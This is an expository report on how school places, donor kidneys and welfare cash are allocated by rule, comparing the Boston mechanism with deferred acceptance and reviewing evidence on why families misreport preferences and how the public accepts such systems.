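# Public acceptance of algorithmic allocation in school matching, organ transplants and welfare

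## How scarce goods are allocated by rule, and what public acceptance means

Public bodies give out many scarce goods without selling them. Cities assign places at popular schools, transplant networks offer the organs of dead donors to patients on a waiting list, and governments pay cash to households they class as poor. Officials usually decide who gets these goods by following a fixed procedure, called an allocation algorithm. It need not involve artificial intelligence. Clerks can run one by hand, for example by serving people in order of arrival.

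These procedures reach many people. SRTR, the US transplant registry, counted 167,230 patients on a US organ waiting list during 2024, and UNOS's *How we match organs* reports 49,064 US transplants in 2025. In welfare, the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025) counts 62 countries with a working social registry, a shared database that helps programmes find and pay households, and puts their combined coverage at 1.1 billion people.

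### A school place, a kidney and a cash grant

Families applying to New York City's public schools list programmes in order of preference, and the city assigns each application a random number. *Random Numbers in Admissions*, by New York City Public Schools, gives the example of a school with 15 seats and 20 applicants. Ten applicants live or study in Brooklyn and have first priority, so they all get in regardless of their random numbers. The other ten compete for the remaining five seats, which go to those with the best numbers. A child's place in line can improve during the match, because applicants ahead may get into schools they ranked higher. In the city's example, a child who is 75th in line for a programme moves up to 45th once 30 applicants ahead have places they prefer. For selective programmes, the city groups applicants by their seventh-grade averages and uses random numbers only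 within each group.

When a kidney donor dies, the organ procurement organisation enters the donor's medical details into a computer network run by UNOS, the non-profit organisation that matches donated organs with patients. The computer removes incompatible candidates and ranks the rest. HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the transplant system, describes two scores that shape the ranking. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) uses eight facts about the donor, such as age and history of diabetes, to estimate how long the kidney will work; a score of 20 means that it should outlast 80 per cent of other kidneys. The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score (EPTS) uses four facts about the patient (age, time on dialysis, any previous transplant, diabetes), and a low score likewise means a long expected benefit. Kidneys with a KDPI of 20 or less go first to patients with an EPTS of 20 or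 less. If none of those patients accepts, the offer passes to any other matching candidate. Waiting time also counts, and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra priority.

In Pakistan, the Benazir Income Support Programme's Kafaalat scheme pays women in poor households 14,500 rupees a quarter, roughly 44 euros. A household ordinarily qualifies only if its poverty score is 32 or below on a scale from 0 to 100, according to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. Official figures for the number of recipients differ. *First Lady Bibi Asifa Bhutto Zardari Briefed on Benazir Income Support Programme* (2026), from the Office of the President of Pakistan, gives 12 million households, while Nukta's *Pakistan expands BISP coverage*, which draws on budget documents, gives about 10 million.

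### Why not price, and what else

Most societies have rejected selling as a way to ration school places and organs, as the computer scientist Sanmay Das (2022) notes in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, though Iran does have a market for kidneys. Selling gives a good to whoever can pay, but people think school places and organs should be allocated by need, merit or equal chances. Selling a cash grant would make no sense, because the price would offset the grant.

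Some economists regret the loss of prices when goods are allocated by rule. *Rationing Transplantable Organs*, an article in the journal of the pro-market Cato Institute, describes how American drivers wasted time and even fuel in petrol queues, and argues that coupons and lotteries may miss the people who most need the good. That is a fair complaint against particular rules, but a weaker argument for prices, which can miss the same people. *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997), a study of where to put nuclear waste, a burden rather than a good, reported that people sometimes prefer a lottery to the market as the fairer procedure, but accept the lottery only when every option in the draw is efficient.

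The next option is to divide the good equally, but this fails when dividing it would destroy it. In *Taming Chance* (1987), the social theorist Jon Elster gives the example of the soldiers at the crucifixion, who split Jesus's garments four ways but cast lots for his seamless coat. Several methods are common when a good can't be divided.

A queue favours patient people but takes up their time. A waiting list avoids this but, on Elster's account, is easier to corrupt. A lottery gives people equal chances and saves the time and expense of comparing them, which matters when patients could die during a long assessment. Professional judgement leaves the choice to a doctor, a head teacher or a committee, who can respond to an unusual case but can also be prejudiced. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients in the 1960s, largely by its members' notions of social worth. Personal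 request, where a relative, a patron or a politician asks whoever controls the good, favours confident and well-connected people.

Two further methods are numerical. A point score is calculated from criteria and weights that people chose. A predictive model is fitted to past data to estimate an outcome, such as survival or poverty, and ranks people by the estimate.

### Four kinds of allocation algorithm

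Queues and lotteries are the simplest allocation algorithms. Four more complex kinds differ in their inputs and in who chose their criteria.

A matching mechanism assigns people using their ranked preferences and the priorities among those people. In New York, families rank the schools. The authorities supply the number of seats, the priority groups and the admissions method, as the city's guide *The Match* sets out. Nobody has to estimate how much a given child would benefit from a school.

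A point score combines facts about each applicant, and a committee or legislature picks the weights. The formula matters as well as the weights. If *x* and *y* are a worker's ability and number of children, an additive score *ax* + *by* counts the tenth child as much as the first in deciding whom to keep during layoffs. In a note that Pies and Viebranz (2007) reproduce in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*, Elster points out that anyone who believes the first child should count for more needs a multiplicative score instead (*x* to the power *a*, times *y* to the power 1 − *a*, with *a* between 0 and 1).

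An optimiser takes an estimate of the benefit from each possible pairing of person and good, then searches for the assignment with the largest total. The designer chooses what to add up. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) lists kidney exchange, housing assistance and refugee resettlement among the uses, and describes efficiency as the typical aim. The choice of aim can change who receives the good. Suppose one kidney is available. Patient A would live one year without it and three with it, patient B four years or ten, and patient C eight years or twelve. A rule of greatest need gives the kidney to A, who is worst off now. A rule of best outcome gives it to C, who will live longest afterwards. An optimiser that maximises total years gives it to B, who gains the most, six years. Das finds that real institutions use all three principles, and thinks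 none of them is best everywhere.

People choose what a predictive model predicts and which data it uses, and the fitting procedure sets the weights. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared a model built on mobile phone data with selection by the community and with the proxy means test, which estimates a household's living standard from easily checked facts such as its assets. The proxy means test was the most accurate. The phone model was more cost-effective where the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen, and the researchers estimate that it would be the best choice, on welfare grounds, for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

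Real systems mix these kinds. New York's selective programmes use a grade-based ranking within a matching mechanism. The American kidney rule contains two small predictive models, the KDPI and the EPTS. Pakistan's poverty score resembles a point score but comes from a proxy means test.

Most school and organ systems are fixed rules, so calling them AI would be misleading. New York publishes the code that generates its random numbers, and that code uses no information about the child. Volunteer committees of professionals, patients and donor families draft the organ policies, and a board approves them before UNOS programs them into the computer. Evidence about these systems therefore applies only partly to AI. It helps explain how people react to losing to a stranger under an impersonal rule, but is much less useful for understanding how they react to an estimate that may be wrong about them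 and uses weights no committee chose. For example, a household turned down by a poverty model can complain that the model misjudged it, a complaint that does not apply to a school lottery.

### Local justice

In *Local Justice* (1992), Elster studied how institutions such as draft boards, transplant teams and universities decide who gets scarce goods, and why some goods are allocated by lottery and others by need. He argues that institutions develop their own principles for each good, and that these do not simply follow from a general theory of a just society. The principles can differ even within one transplant network. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe a system that ranks kidney candidates mainly by waiting time and liver candidates by their risk of dying on the list.

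Elster's allocation principles include equality (including lotteries), time (queues, seniority), status (age, residence, nationality) and the person's situation (need, efficiency, past contribution). He wrote that allocation schemes mix principles with virtually no exceptions. A single principle can also be interpreted in several ways. In kidney allocation, "efficiency" could mean the lowest risk of rejection, the most years off dialysis or the cheapest treatment, and each would favour different patients.

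Elster explained the mixtures as the result of bargaining between groups with different aims. Legislators and other central authorities care about overall efficiency. Doctors and admissions officers care about fairness and good results within their own field, and like to keep their discretion. Applicants want to receive the good. Public opinion mostly plays a part when a scandal reveals that an institution has discriminated, wasted the good or taken bribes. Something similar seems to have happened in transplantation. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's description of a later volume that Elster edited on the United States, the public came to see doctors' personal discretion over patients as more inequitable than compassionate. Elster saw a long-term trend towards "robust" procedures, which give officials no discretion and applicants no way to manipulate the outcome.

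Pies and Viebranz object that he observed this drift without properly explaining it, since it runs against the interests of the officials who allocate. In their explanation, a scandal at one institution damages all the others, but each institution weighs only the damage to itself. Each therefore does too little to prevent scandals, and together they bring on strict rules that none of them wanted. This explanation is reasoned from incentives and would need checking against historical cases.

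Mechanical rules can sometimes be manipulated, however. The economist Alvin Roth (1993), reviewing *Local Justice*, described American doctors who had begun putting fetuses on the waiting list for organs so that the children would already have waiting time at birth. The rule had removed the doctors' discretion over the ranking but still let them decide when a patient joined the list.

### Acceptance, resistance and gaming

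The fetus listings are an example of gaming, which means changing what one reports or does to rank higher without gaining the need or merit that the rule is meant to reward. Misreporting is a wider term for submitting an untrue ranking or fact, whether or not it helps. The New York schools office tells families that they gain no advantage by listing schools out of their true order of preference, so a parent who puts a less preferred school first because admission seems more likely has misreported and gained nothing. To detect gaming or misreporting, researchers need other evidence to compare with the report, such as an audit or a later survey. Das describes work on audits prompted by accounts of people lying about their circumstances to get a better score for homelessness services in Los Angeles.

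In terms of behaviour, people accept a system when they use it and abide by its result even though they could do otherwise. Researchers can survey people's opinions of a procedure or measure take-up, the share of eligible people who apply for or accept the good. Surveys are the only practical way to ask about a procedure that does not exist yet, or to have the same person compare a computer with a doctor. Take-up is a poor measure of acceptance where people have no alternative. For example, a patient with failing kidneys will join the transplant waiting list whatever she thinks of how it ranks patients.

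Resistance is action to escape, overturn or abolish a system or its decisions. People can appeal single decisions, but someone who appeals against a mistake may still approve of the rule. Lawsuits can challenge the rule itself, and political repeal shows that opposition has reached people with the power to end it. Some resistance happens outside official channels. *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), a critique by the campaign group the Bretton Woods Project, quotes British government guidance that linked excluded people's perceptions of proxy means tests in Mexico, Nicaragua, Indonesia and Lebanon to tension, unrest and even conflict.

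Behaviour can also be a reaction to something other than the allocation rule. Donations from deceased donors in the United States fell in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade, and experts cited in HealthDay's *Mistrust Fuels Drop in Deceased Organ Donations, Kidney Transplants* (2026) suspected that publicised incidents had damaged trust. Those incidents involved staff preparing patients for organ removal despite signs that something was wrong, not decisions about who receives the organs.

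None of these measures settles whether a system deserves to be accepted. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a system has the right to decide. Normative legitimacy is whether it has that right by some defended standard. Theories disagree about how much people's belief affects whether the system has the right. Elster's history of fourteenth-century Florence shows how much the two kinds of legitimacy can differ. Every three years, the city's districts and other bodies nominated several thousand citizens for office, and a committee of 144 voted on each in secret. Officials chose the government by lot from bags holding the approved names. The city never made public who had passed the vote. Elster thinks the hope of a future turn in office probably kept many citizens from making trouble, including some whose names were not in the bags.

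## How school matching algorithms work and when gaming them pays

Whether a family can gain by misreporting its preferences depends on the matching mechanism. New York can tell families to list schools in their true order because it uses deferred acceptance, under which a family gains nothing by listing them in any other order. Boston used another mechanism until 2005, and its officials gave nearly the opposite advice. Their 2004 guide suggested that parents consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their "first choice". Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues note in *The Boston Public School Match* that the quotation marks were the guide's own.

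### The Boston mechanism

Boston's old procedure is known as the Boston mechanism, or immediate acceptance. Families submit ranked lists of schools, and a computer assigns students in rounds. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and admits them in priority order until it runs out of seats or applicants. These admissions are final. In the second round, each school with seats left considers the unassigned students who ranked it second, and later rounds continue down the lists in the same way.

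Published rules set each student's priority. For half the seats at most schools, students already at the school or at one that fed into it came first. Next came children who lived in the school's walk zone and had a sibling there, then other siblings, then other walk-zone children, then everyone else. For the other half of the seats, the walk zone did not count. A lottery number broke ties.

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Students A and B both rank them X, Y, Z, and student C ranks them Y, X, Z. X gives priority to A, then B, then C, and Y gives B priority over C. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, A and B apply to X in the first round and C applies to Y. X admits A, and Y admits C. B applies to Y in the second round, but it is full, so B ends up at Z, B's last choice. If B ranks Y first instead, both B and C apply to Y in the first round, and Y admits B, who has higher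 priority. A still gets X, and C goes to Z.

When B reports honestly, B has justified envy, because B prefers Y to Z and Y's seat went to someone with lower priority for it. The mechanism uses a school's priority order only to choose among students who ranked the school equally high, so a first-choice applicant with the worst priority beats a second-choice applicant with the best. B's misreport is gaming, since B changed only the list, but it is hard to blame B for recovering a seat to which B already had the better claim.

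Gaming the Boston mechanism tends to pay when a student's favourite school is popular, her priority there is poor, and she could get into another school she likes nearly as much by listing it first. Otherwise, listing her favourite first may be a sensible gamble. Whatever her preferences, it is a mistake to list a school second if more students rank it first than it has seats. The school fills up in the first round, so she wastes a round in which another school might still have had room. In a laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, cited in Che, Grenet and He's *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), about 80 per cent of subjects misreported their preferences under this mechanism.

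### Deferred acceptance

The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published deferred acceptance (DA) in 1962. Students again apply to their first choices, but schools only hold applicants provisionally. A school with more applicants than seats keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Each rejected student applies to the next school on her list, which compares her with the students it is already holding. If it is full, it rejects whichever of them has the lowest priority. Places become final when there are no more rejections.

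In the example, X holds A and rejects B, while Y holds C. B then applies to Y, which drops C because B has higher priority. C tries X, loses to A, and goes to Z. B gets Y by reporting honestly, whereas under the Boston mechanism B could get it only by misreporting, and nobody has justified envy.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. Deferred acceptance (DA) has this property for students because a student's list determines only the order in which she applies, not her priority at any school. A school that is provisionally holding a place for one student will give it to a higher-priority student who applies later, so being rejected elsewhere first doesn't hurt a student's chances. Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and separately Alvin Roth, proved in the early 1980s that a student also can't gain by making a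 false application that pushes out another student, who pushes out a third, until a better seat comes free. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found that many parents misreported under DA anyway, but that doing so never improved their result and rarely changed it.

The guarantee depends on families being able to list as many schools as they like. Where officials cap the length of the list, a student whose favourites are all popular may do better to replace one of them with a safer school. Che and colleagues describe such caps as common and report that they can leave more students without a place. The guarantee also covers only students, so schools that set their own priorities could still gain by misstating them. This was not a concern in Boston, where the central administration set the priorities.

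### A swap that DA rules out

Respecting priorities can leave students with worse schools than they could otherwise get. Another example has three different students and three different schools, again with one seat each. The priority order at school R does not matter.

| Student | Ranking of schools | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Q, P, R | P | D, F, E |
| E | P, Q, R | Q | E, D, F |
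| F | P, Q, R | R | any |

D applies to Q, while E and F apply to P. P holds F and rejects E, who applies to Q and displaces D. D then applies to P and displaces F. F applies to Q, is rejected, and ends up at R. The result is D at P, E at Q and F at R.

D and E each have their second choice. If they swapped schools, both would have their first choice and F would still be at R. But F has higher priority than E at P, so F would then have justified envy. F's application to P didn't get F a place there, but it set off the chain of rejections that kept D and E out of their first choices. Swaps of this kind became the subject of a public dispute in Amsterdam.

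Gale and Shapley showed that every student does at least as well under deferred acceptance (DA) as under any other assignment without justified envy. A better result for D and E would therefore require giving up some of the protection that priorities provide.

The top trading cycles mechanism makes such trades. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Some of these arrows must form a closed loop. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school she is pointing to, and the student and the seat are then removed. The remaining students and schools point again. In this example D points to Q, Q to E, E to P, and P back to D, so D gets Q and E gets P in the first step. F is left with R. In the earlier example there is nothing to trade, and the result is the same as under DA.

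Top trading cycles is also strategy-proof. Any chain of arrows that leads to a student stays in place until she leaves, so she loses no opportunity by pointing to her favorite remaining school first. Its weakness is that it can produce justified envy. New Orleans is the only school system known to have used it, and switched to DA after a year, partly because officials found it hard to explain how top trading cycles treated priorities.

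### Why Boston changed in 2005

In 2003 the economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez published an analysis of the Boston mechanism's weaknesses, and the *Boston Globe* reported on it. School officials then invited them, with Roth and Parag Pathak, to a meeting that October. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) recall in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that staff at first doubted that parents misreported their preferences. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and staff named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, staff replied that of course they didn't, because you couldn't get in without priority.

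Parents' choices in the 2001–02 admissions data showed the same thinking. The Lyndon had 50 seats; 151 students ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second. The Quincy had 112 seats; 187 ranked it first and 35 second. Across all elementary schools over four years, the gap between first and second choices was larger where demand had exceeded the seats the year before. That pattern fits parents avoiding wasted second choices, whereas a drop at a single school might only mean that few people outside its neighbourhood wanted it. In the minutes of a 2003 meeting, the West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer organisation, recommended either putting an undersubscribed school first, or putting a popular one first and a "safe" one second.

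Other families did not know this. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 listed two overdemanded schools as their top two choices, and 782 of those got no school on their list. Deleting the second choice would have secured a listed school for 63 of the 782. That is a small number to justify a reform, but it is a lower bound, because it counts only one kind of mistake and only the simplest way to fix it. Deleting the first choice instead would have placed 308 of the 782, but some of these families may have taken a reasonable risk that did not work out.

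Boston's published results had hidden the problem. About 80 per cent of students got their stated first choice, but many parents had listed that school first because they expected to get in. When the economists ran all three mechanisms on the same submitted lists for elementary schools, the Boston mechanism gave 77.9 per cent of students their stated first choice, against 73.7 per cent under deferred acceptance and 74.1 per cent under top trading cycles.

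At a public hearing in June 2005, a father described telling other parents, "don't make your first choice your first choice." He said the old system was cruel to parents who were not savvy and angered those who were. Superintendent Thomas Payzant recommended DA, saying it would let families list their true choices safely and "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all. His staff added that they could then give simple advice and learn which schools families really wanted.

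A community task force had preferred top trading cycles. The economists told the School Committee that the choice depended on whether anyone would mind if two families traded their priorities. Payzant thought some priorities, such as a sibling's, belonged to a particular school and should not be traded. The committee voted for DA in July 2005.

### England and Chicago

England's 2007 School Admissions Code banned "first preference first" rules nationally. Under these rules, a school gave priority to children whose parents had listed it higher. Where every school in an area used the rule, admissions amounted to the Boston mechanism. The education department said that such rules made admissions "unnecessarily complex to parents", and the education secretary, Alan Johnson, complained that they forced many parents to play an "admissions game".

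In 2009, Chicago officials dropped the city's matching mechanism in the middle of an admissions round. More than 14,000 children had applied for 3,040 seats at nine selective high schools when officials noticed that some high scorers were losing out because of the order in which they had listed the schools. They asked the applicants to submit new lists.

As far as Pathak and Sönmez (2013) could establish in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, no economists guided either reform. This makes it less likely that officials objected to gaming only because economists had persuaded them to. Yet Chicago and several English authorities chose replacements that families could still manipulate. Pathak and Sönmez defend these changes as progress by a strict test, which counts one mechanism as more manipulable than another if somebody could gain by misreporting preferences in every situation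 where somebody could under the other, and in at least one more. By this test, Chicago's old mechanism was more manipulable than its new one.

### Strategy-proofness as fairness

Economists had usually valued strategy-proofness as a means to some other end, such as an efficient assignment, but in Boston it became a goal in itself. The argument is that under the old mechanism a child's school depended partly on whether her parents understood the rules, knew last year's application numbers or belonged to a well-informed group. The city meant to give priority based on siblings and distance, not on parents' skill at filling in forms. A strategy-proof mechanism stops that skill from mattering, at least as long as families trust the advice to rank schools honestly.

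*Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) summarises a 2008 result by Pathak and Sönmez for schools that rank all students strictly, with no ties. In the equilibrium that suits strategic students best, they do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, and a student does at least as well being strategic as being honest. Real schools have many ties, however, and Babaioff and colleagues show that this can reverse the advantage. A group of honest families can gain if others know that it will list a popular school first whatever the odds, because strategic families may then avoid that school, leaving the group with less competition.

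Something like this seems to have happened in England. Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2025), in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, compared 16 local authorities that had to abandon the Boston mechanism with 49 that had used DA all along. After the ban, disadvantaged pupils in the 16 areas lost ground relative to better-off pupils. The gap in value added between the schools the two groups attended widened by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.4. Value added measures how much a school raises the share of pupils with good exam results at 16. Disadvantaged pupils' chances of entering a selective school, which admits by entrance test, also fell by 1.1 points, and by 2.5 points where competition was strongest. The researchers think better-off parents had been avoiding selective schools for fear of wasting their first preference, and that once a failed application no longer hurt their chances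 elsewhere, they applied and took places that disadvantaged children would have had.

These effects are modest, and the gap in exam achievement did not widen. The researchers lacked data on what individual parents wanted, so they could measure the quality of the schools that children attended but not whether families were happier with them. The ban had a different effect in areas where only some schools had favoured first preferences. There, the schools forced to stop enrolled 3.9 percentage points more disadvantaged pupils than other schools.

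The English results narrow the fairness argument but do not refute it. A procedure that treats strategic and naive applicants equally does not guarantee that poorer children will end up in better schools, particularly where entrance tests decide priority and better-off children tend to score higher. A government that wants that outcome has to change the priorities or reserve seats.

### Letting families show how much they want a school

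One parent at the Boston hearings objected to "a system that takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize". Economists have made a similar complaint more formally. A ranked list shows that a family prefers one school to another but not by how much. Under the Boston mechanism, a family can show how strongly it prefers a school by using its first choice on it despite the risk of rejection.

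Che and colleagues give an example with three students and a popular school, a decent one and a poor one, each with one seat. All three students rank the schools in that order, and lotteries decide between the students. Two students value the schools at 4, 1 and 0, and the third values them at 3, 2 and 0. Under DA each student has a one-third chance of each school, which is worth 5/3 to all of them. Under the Boston mechanism the third student does best to list the decent school first. She is then certain to get it, which is worth 2 to her. The other two each have an even chance of the popular school, which is also worth 2, so her misreporting leaves all three better off than under DA.

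Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda proved that this holds for any number of schools, as long as all students rank the schools in the same order, there are no priorities, and students play a symmetric equilibrium. A student could pick one of the others at random and copy that student's strategy. This would give her an average chance at every school, which is what she gets under DA. In equilibrium she chooses the list that is best for her, so she must do at least as well as under DA.

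The outcome also depends on whether students have an alternative to the public schools. Suppose the third student could attend a private school worth 1.6 to her. Applying to the popular school is now worth the risk, with an average value of 2.2 to her, and the average for the keen students falls back to 5/3. Her willingness to take risks now reflects her parents' money as much as her wishes. In Barcelona only 4 per cent of schools are private, but 14 per cent of families who used risky strategies enrolled in one after missing their preferred public school.

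Whether people find the equilibrium is also doubtful. Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, ran a laboratory test with five students and three schools that everyone ranked in the same order. Under the Boston mechanism, the students with top priority should have listed the best school first and the worst second, because the second-best school would be full by the second round. Even with repetition and feedback, subjects were far from playing their best responses. In another setting, students' preferences were unrelated and honesty was an equilibrium under both Boston and deferred acceptance. Subjects were about equally honest under each, and Boston gave better results. The researchers warn that this does not make Boston a good choice for most school systems.

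In real school systems, the comparison also depends on how well families judge their chances of admission. Studies that infer families' preferences from their submitted lists generally find higher average welfare under the Boston mechanism, but they usually assume that most families judge their chances well. When Adam Kapor and colleagues surveyed families in New Haven, they found that beliefs about admission chances were off by as much as 37 percentage points on average. Once they allowed for these errors, average welfare was higher under deferred acceptance (DA). Researchers in Amsterdam found a similar reversal. These findings are the strongest evidence against the Boston mechanism because they take into account that families may gain by expressing how strongly they prefer a school, and still show that families lose more through their mistakes.

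A simpler defence of the Boston mechanism is that it gets students into schools they rank higher, if they report their preferences honestly. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, simulated markets of 10,000 students and 10,000 one-seat schools, with random preferences. On average, students got their 8.44th choice under the Boston mechanism and their 9.74th under DA. This relative advantage vanishes as the market grows, because both mechanisms continue until every school has received an application. With *n* schools and random applications, that takes about *n* ln *n* applications in total, or ln *n* per student. Real families tend to want the same schools, so the result is a weaker guide to outcomes in any actual city.

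Some designs try to keep rankings honest while letting families show how strongly they want a particular school. In one proposal, choice-augmented DA, students submit an ordinary list and also name a target school, which favours them when it breaks ties. In the three-student example, the third student would name the decent school and get it, as under the Boston mechanism. The ranking remains strategy-proof, but families still have to choose their target school strategically.

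Many systems still favour applicants who rank a school highly. Echenique and Pereyra (2026), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities*, give French-speaking Belgium and Taiwan as examples. They show that a planner who cares about giving students their first choices can usually improve on DA without making misreporting worthwhile. If each school runs its own lottery, and students have some chance of a seat at each school but no guarantee, a student does strictly better by ranking schools honestly, so a small bonus for ranking a school first will not tempt her to lie. But the bonus must be small, and the planner has to know how strongly students with each ranking prefer one school to the next, which their lists don't show.

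## Why families misreport their preferences when honesty is the best strategy

Under deferred acceptance (DA), students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, but many people do so anyway. Misreporting is hard to detect outside a laboratory because researchers rarely know what a family really wants. A parent who ranks an ordinary school above a famous one may simply prefer it. Psychology graduate admissions in Israel gave researchers a way around this problem.

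Israeli psychology departments adopted a version of DA in 2014. Some programmes offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions. For master's students they were worth between about $2,000 and $23,000 a year, so almost nobody could have preferred to go without one. *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2016) examined 704 lists that included the unfunded version of such a place. Yet 137 of them (19.5 per cent) ranked it above the funded version or left the funded version out.

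Conditions for honest reporting were unusually good. Every email and letter from the matching system advised applicants to rank truthfully. They could list as many places as they liked, programmes never saw the lists, and a warning appeared if someone ranked only the funded or only the unfunded version of a place. Dislike of scholarships is unlikely to explain the misreporting, because 24 of the 289 lists that included several programmes with both versions favoured the funded place at one programme but not at another.

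### Leaving out the best schools in Barbados

In Barbados, children take an entrance exam for secondary school, and the government assigns them to schools in order of their scores. Each child gets the highest-ranked school on the parents' list that still has room, which is a special case of deferred acceptance (DA). Parents submit their lists in January, before the exam in May, so they have to guess how well their child will do. In 1996 the government cut the maximum list length from 15 schools to nine and required the third to ninth choices to be in the family's own zone.

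Beuermann and Pariguana (2025), in *Constrained School Choice and the Demand for Effective Schools*, found that parents responded by leaving out the most selective schools. The share listing Harrison College, the most popular first choice, fell by about 30 percentage points, with a similar fall for Queens College. To allow for other changes at the time, the researchers compared these parents with the parents of the top 1 per cent of scorers, who had little reason to leave out a selective school. This more cautious method gave falls of 20 and 19 points.

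These parents may not have been mistaken, since a cap on list length removes DA's guarantee that honesty is best. Even with a cap, however, families never gain by ranking the schools they list in the wrong order, as Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023) explain in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*. Israel is therefore the clearer case of people misreporting against their own interests.

The new lists in Barbados hardly changed where children went to school. Both before and after 1996, about half of the places at the four most selective schools went to pupils from the same ten primary schools, which are in wealthier neighbourhoods. Beuermann and Pariguana add in the 2026 version of the paper that fewer than 10 per cent of the children who scored high enough for a selective school had parents who had not applied to one.

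The omissions made the lists a poor guide to what parents wanted. If the researchers assumed that parents listed the schools they liked best, parents seemed not to care how much a school improved exam results or later wages, once the quality of its pupils was taken into account. If they assumed instead that each child went to the school the parents liked best among those that would have admitted the child, parents seemed to care a lot about both. Officials in Boston had hoped that DA would show them which schools families wanted, but it may not do so under a tight cap.

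### An experiment with parents

In the laboratory, researchers can pay people according to the school they get, so they know which school each person should want. Almost all such experiments have used university students, but Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents from around Colchester in England, along with 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 people competed for 18 seats at seven schools. Each person's favourite school paid £55, the next £40, and the last £2. Participants saw how many seats each school had, how many people had priority over them there and how many others had it as their favourite, then ranked all seven schools once.

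The researchers assigned 108 parents to each of three mechanisms: DA, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) and the rank-minimising mechanism. Only DA is strategy-proof. EADA runs DA, finalises the assignments at schools that rejected nobody, and runs DA again with everyone else. In the earlier example with students D, E and F, it would leave F at school R and give D and E their first choices. The rank-minimising mechanism ignores priorities and minimises the sum of the ranks that families gave their assigned schools.

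| Parents | DA | EADA | Rank-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted an honest list | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Got a worse school by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Got a better school by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Average rank of school received | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Average rank if everyone had been honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Had justified envy | 14% | 29% | 51% |

Honesty did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the mechanisms, so the parents do not seem to have responded to DA's guarantee. But misreporting hurt parents much more under some mechanisms than others. Under DA, about 80 of the 108 parents misreported, and only 14 got a worse school as a result, falling by more than two places on average. Under EADA, twice as many parents hurt themselves, and the mechanism lost most of its advantage over DA. The rank-minimising mechanism gave parents schools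 they ranked higher, but half of them had justified envy.

Under DA, the students were about as honest as the parents, with 26 per cent giving true lists when the payments were the same and 18 per cent when they were halved. However, the students made more elementary errors. Among participants under DA whose priority was high enough to guarantee them their favourite school, one of 24 parents failed to put it first, compared with 16 of 48 students. The parents' other misreports therefore look more deliberate.

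Freer and colleagues argue that gross misunderstanding is unlikely to explain these results, since 88 per cent of parents passed a quiz on the mechanism. But the quiz tested only the procedure. For DA, it asked whether a student whom a school accepts in the first round is sure to keep the place. A parent could answer correctly without realising that honesty is the best strategy, which the instructions did not state.

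### Why earlier experiments found more honesty

Honesty under DA was much more common in most earlier experiments. In Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez's 2006 study, 56 to 72 per cent of participants gave true lists, depending on how the experimenters set the payments. Freer and colleagues cite a rate of only 16 per cent from a study by Pablo Guillen and Róbert Veszteg, but according to Rees-Jones and Shorrer, that figure comes from a reversed version of DA in which the best strategy was to rank the schools backwards. Under ordinary DA, 68 per cent of Guillen and Veszteg's participants played the best strategy.

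What participants were told may explain part of the gap. Chen and Sönmez told people nothing about what others wanted. Freer and colleagues showed them how much competition they faced at each school. This is more realistic, since real parents often have a rough idea of the competition, but it may encourage people to weigh their chances, which they don't need to do to list schools honestly.

Another experiment, by Claudia Cerrone and colleagues, found that 44 per cent of people were honest under DA and 67 per cent under EADA. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of five and saw everyone's preferences and priorities. Practice probably does not explain the higher rates, because honesty under EADA stayed flat across the rounds. Freer and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so the cause of the gap remains uncertain.

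### Misunderstanding and distrust

People may misreport their preferences because they do not understand why honesty is best. DA's rules are easy to follow, but the proof that nobody can do better than by submitting an honest list was difficult enough to appear in mathematics and operations research journals. Results from the reversed mechanism suggest that even many honest people do not understand the incentives. If they did, they should have done about as well when the best strategy was to rank the schools backwards. Many may have listed the schools in order of payment because it seemed natural.

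People may also apply habits learned elsewhere. Under the Boston mechanism, and in many ordinary applications, aiming too high can lose you a place you could have had. In a 2014 survey of the Israeli applicants, 18 per cent said there was an advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, even though the question included a reminder that the organisers had said there was none. Most of this group could not explain the advantage.

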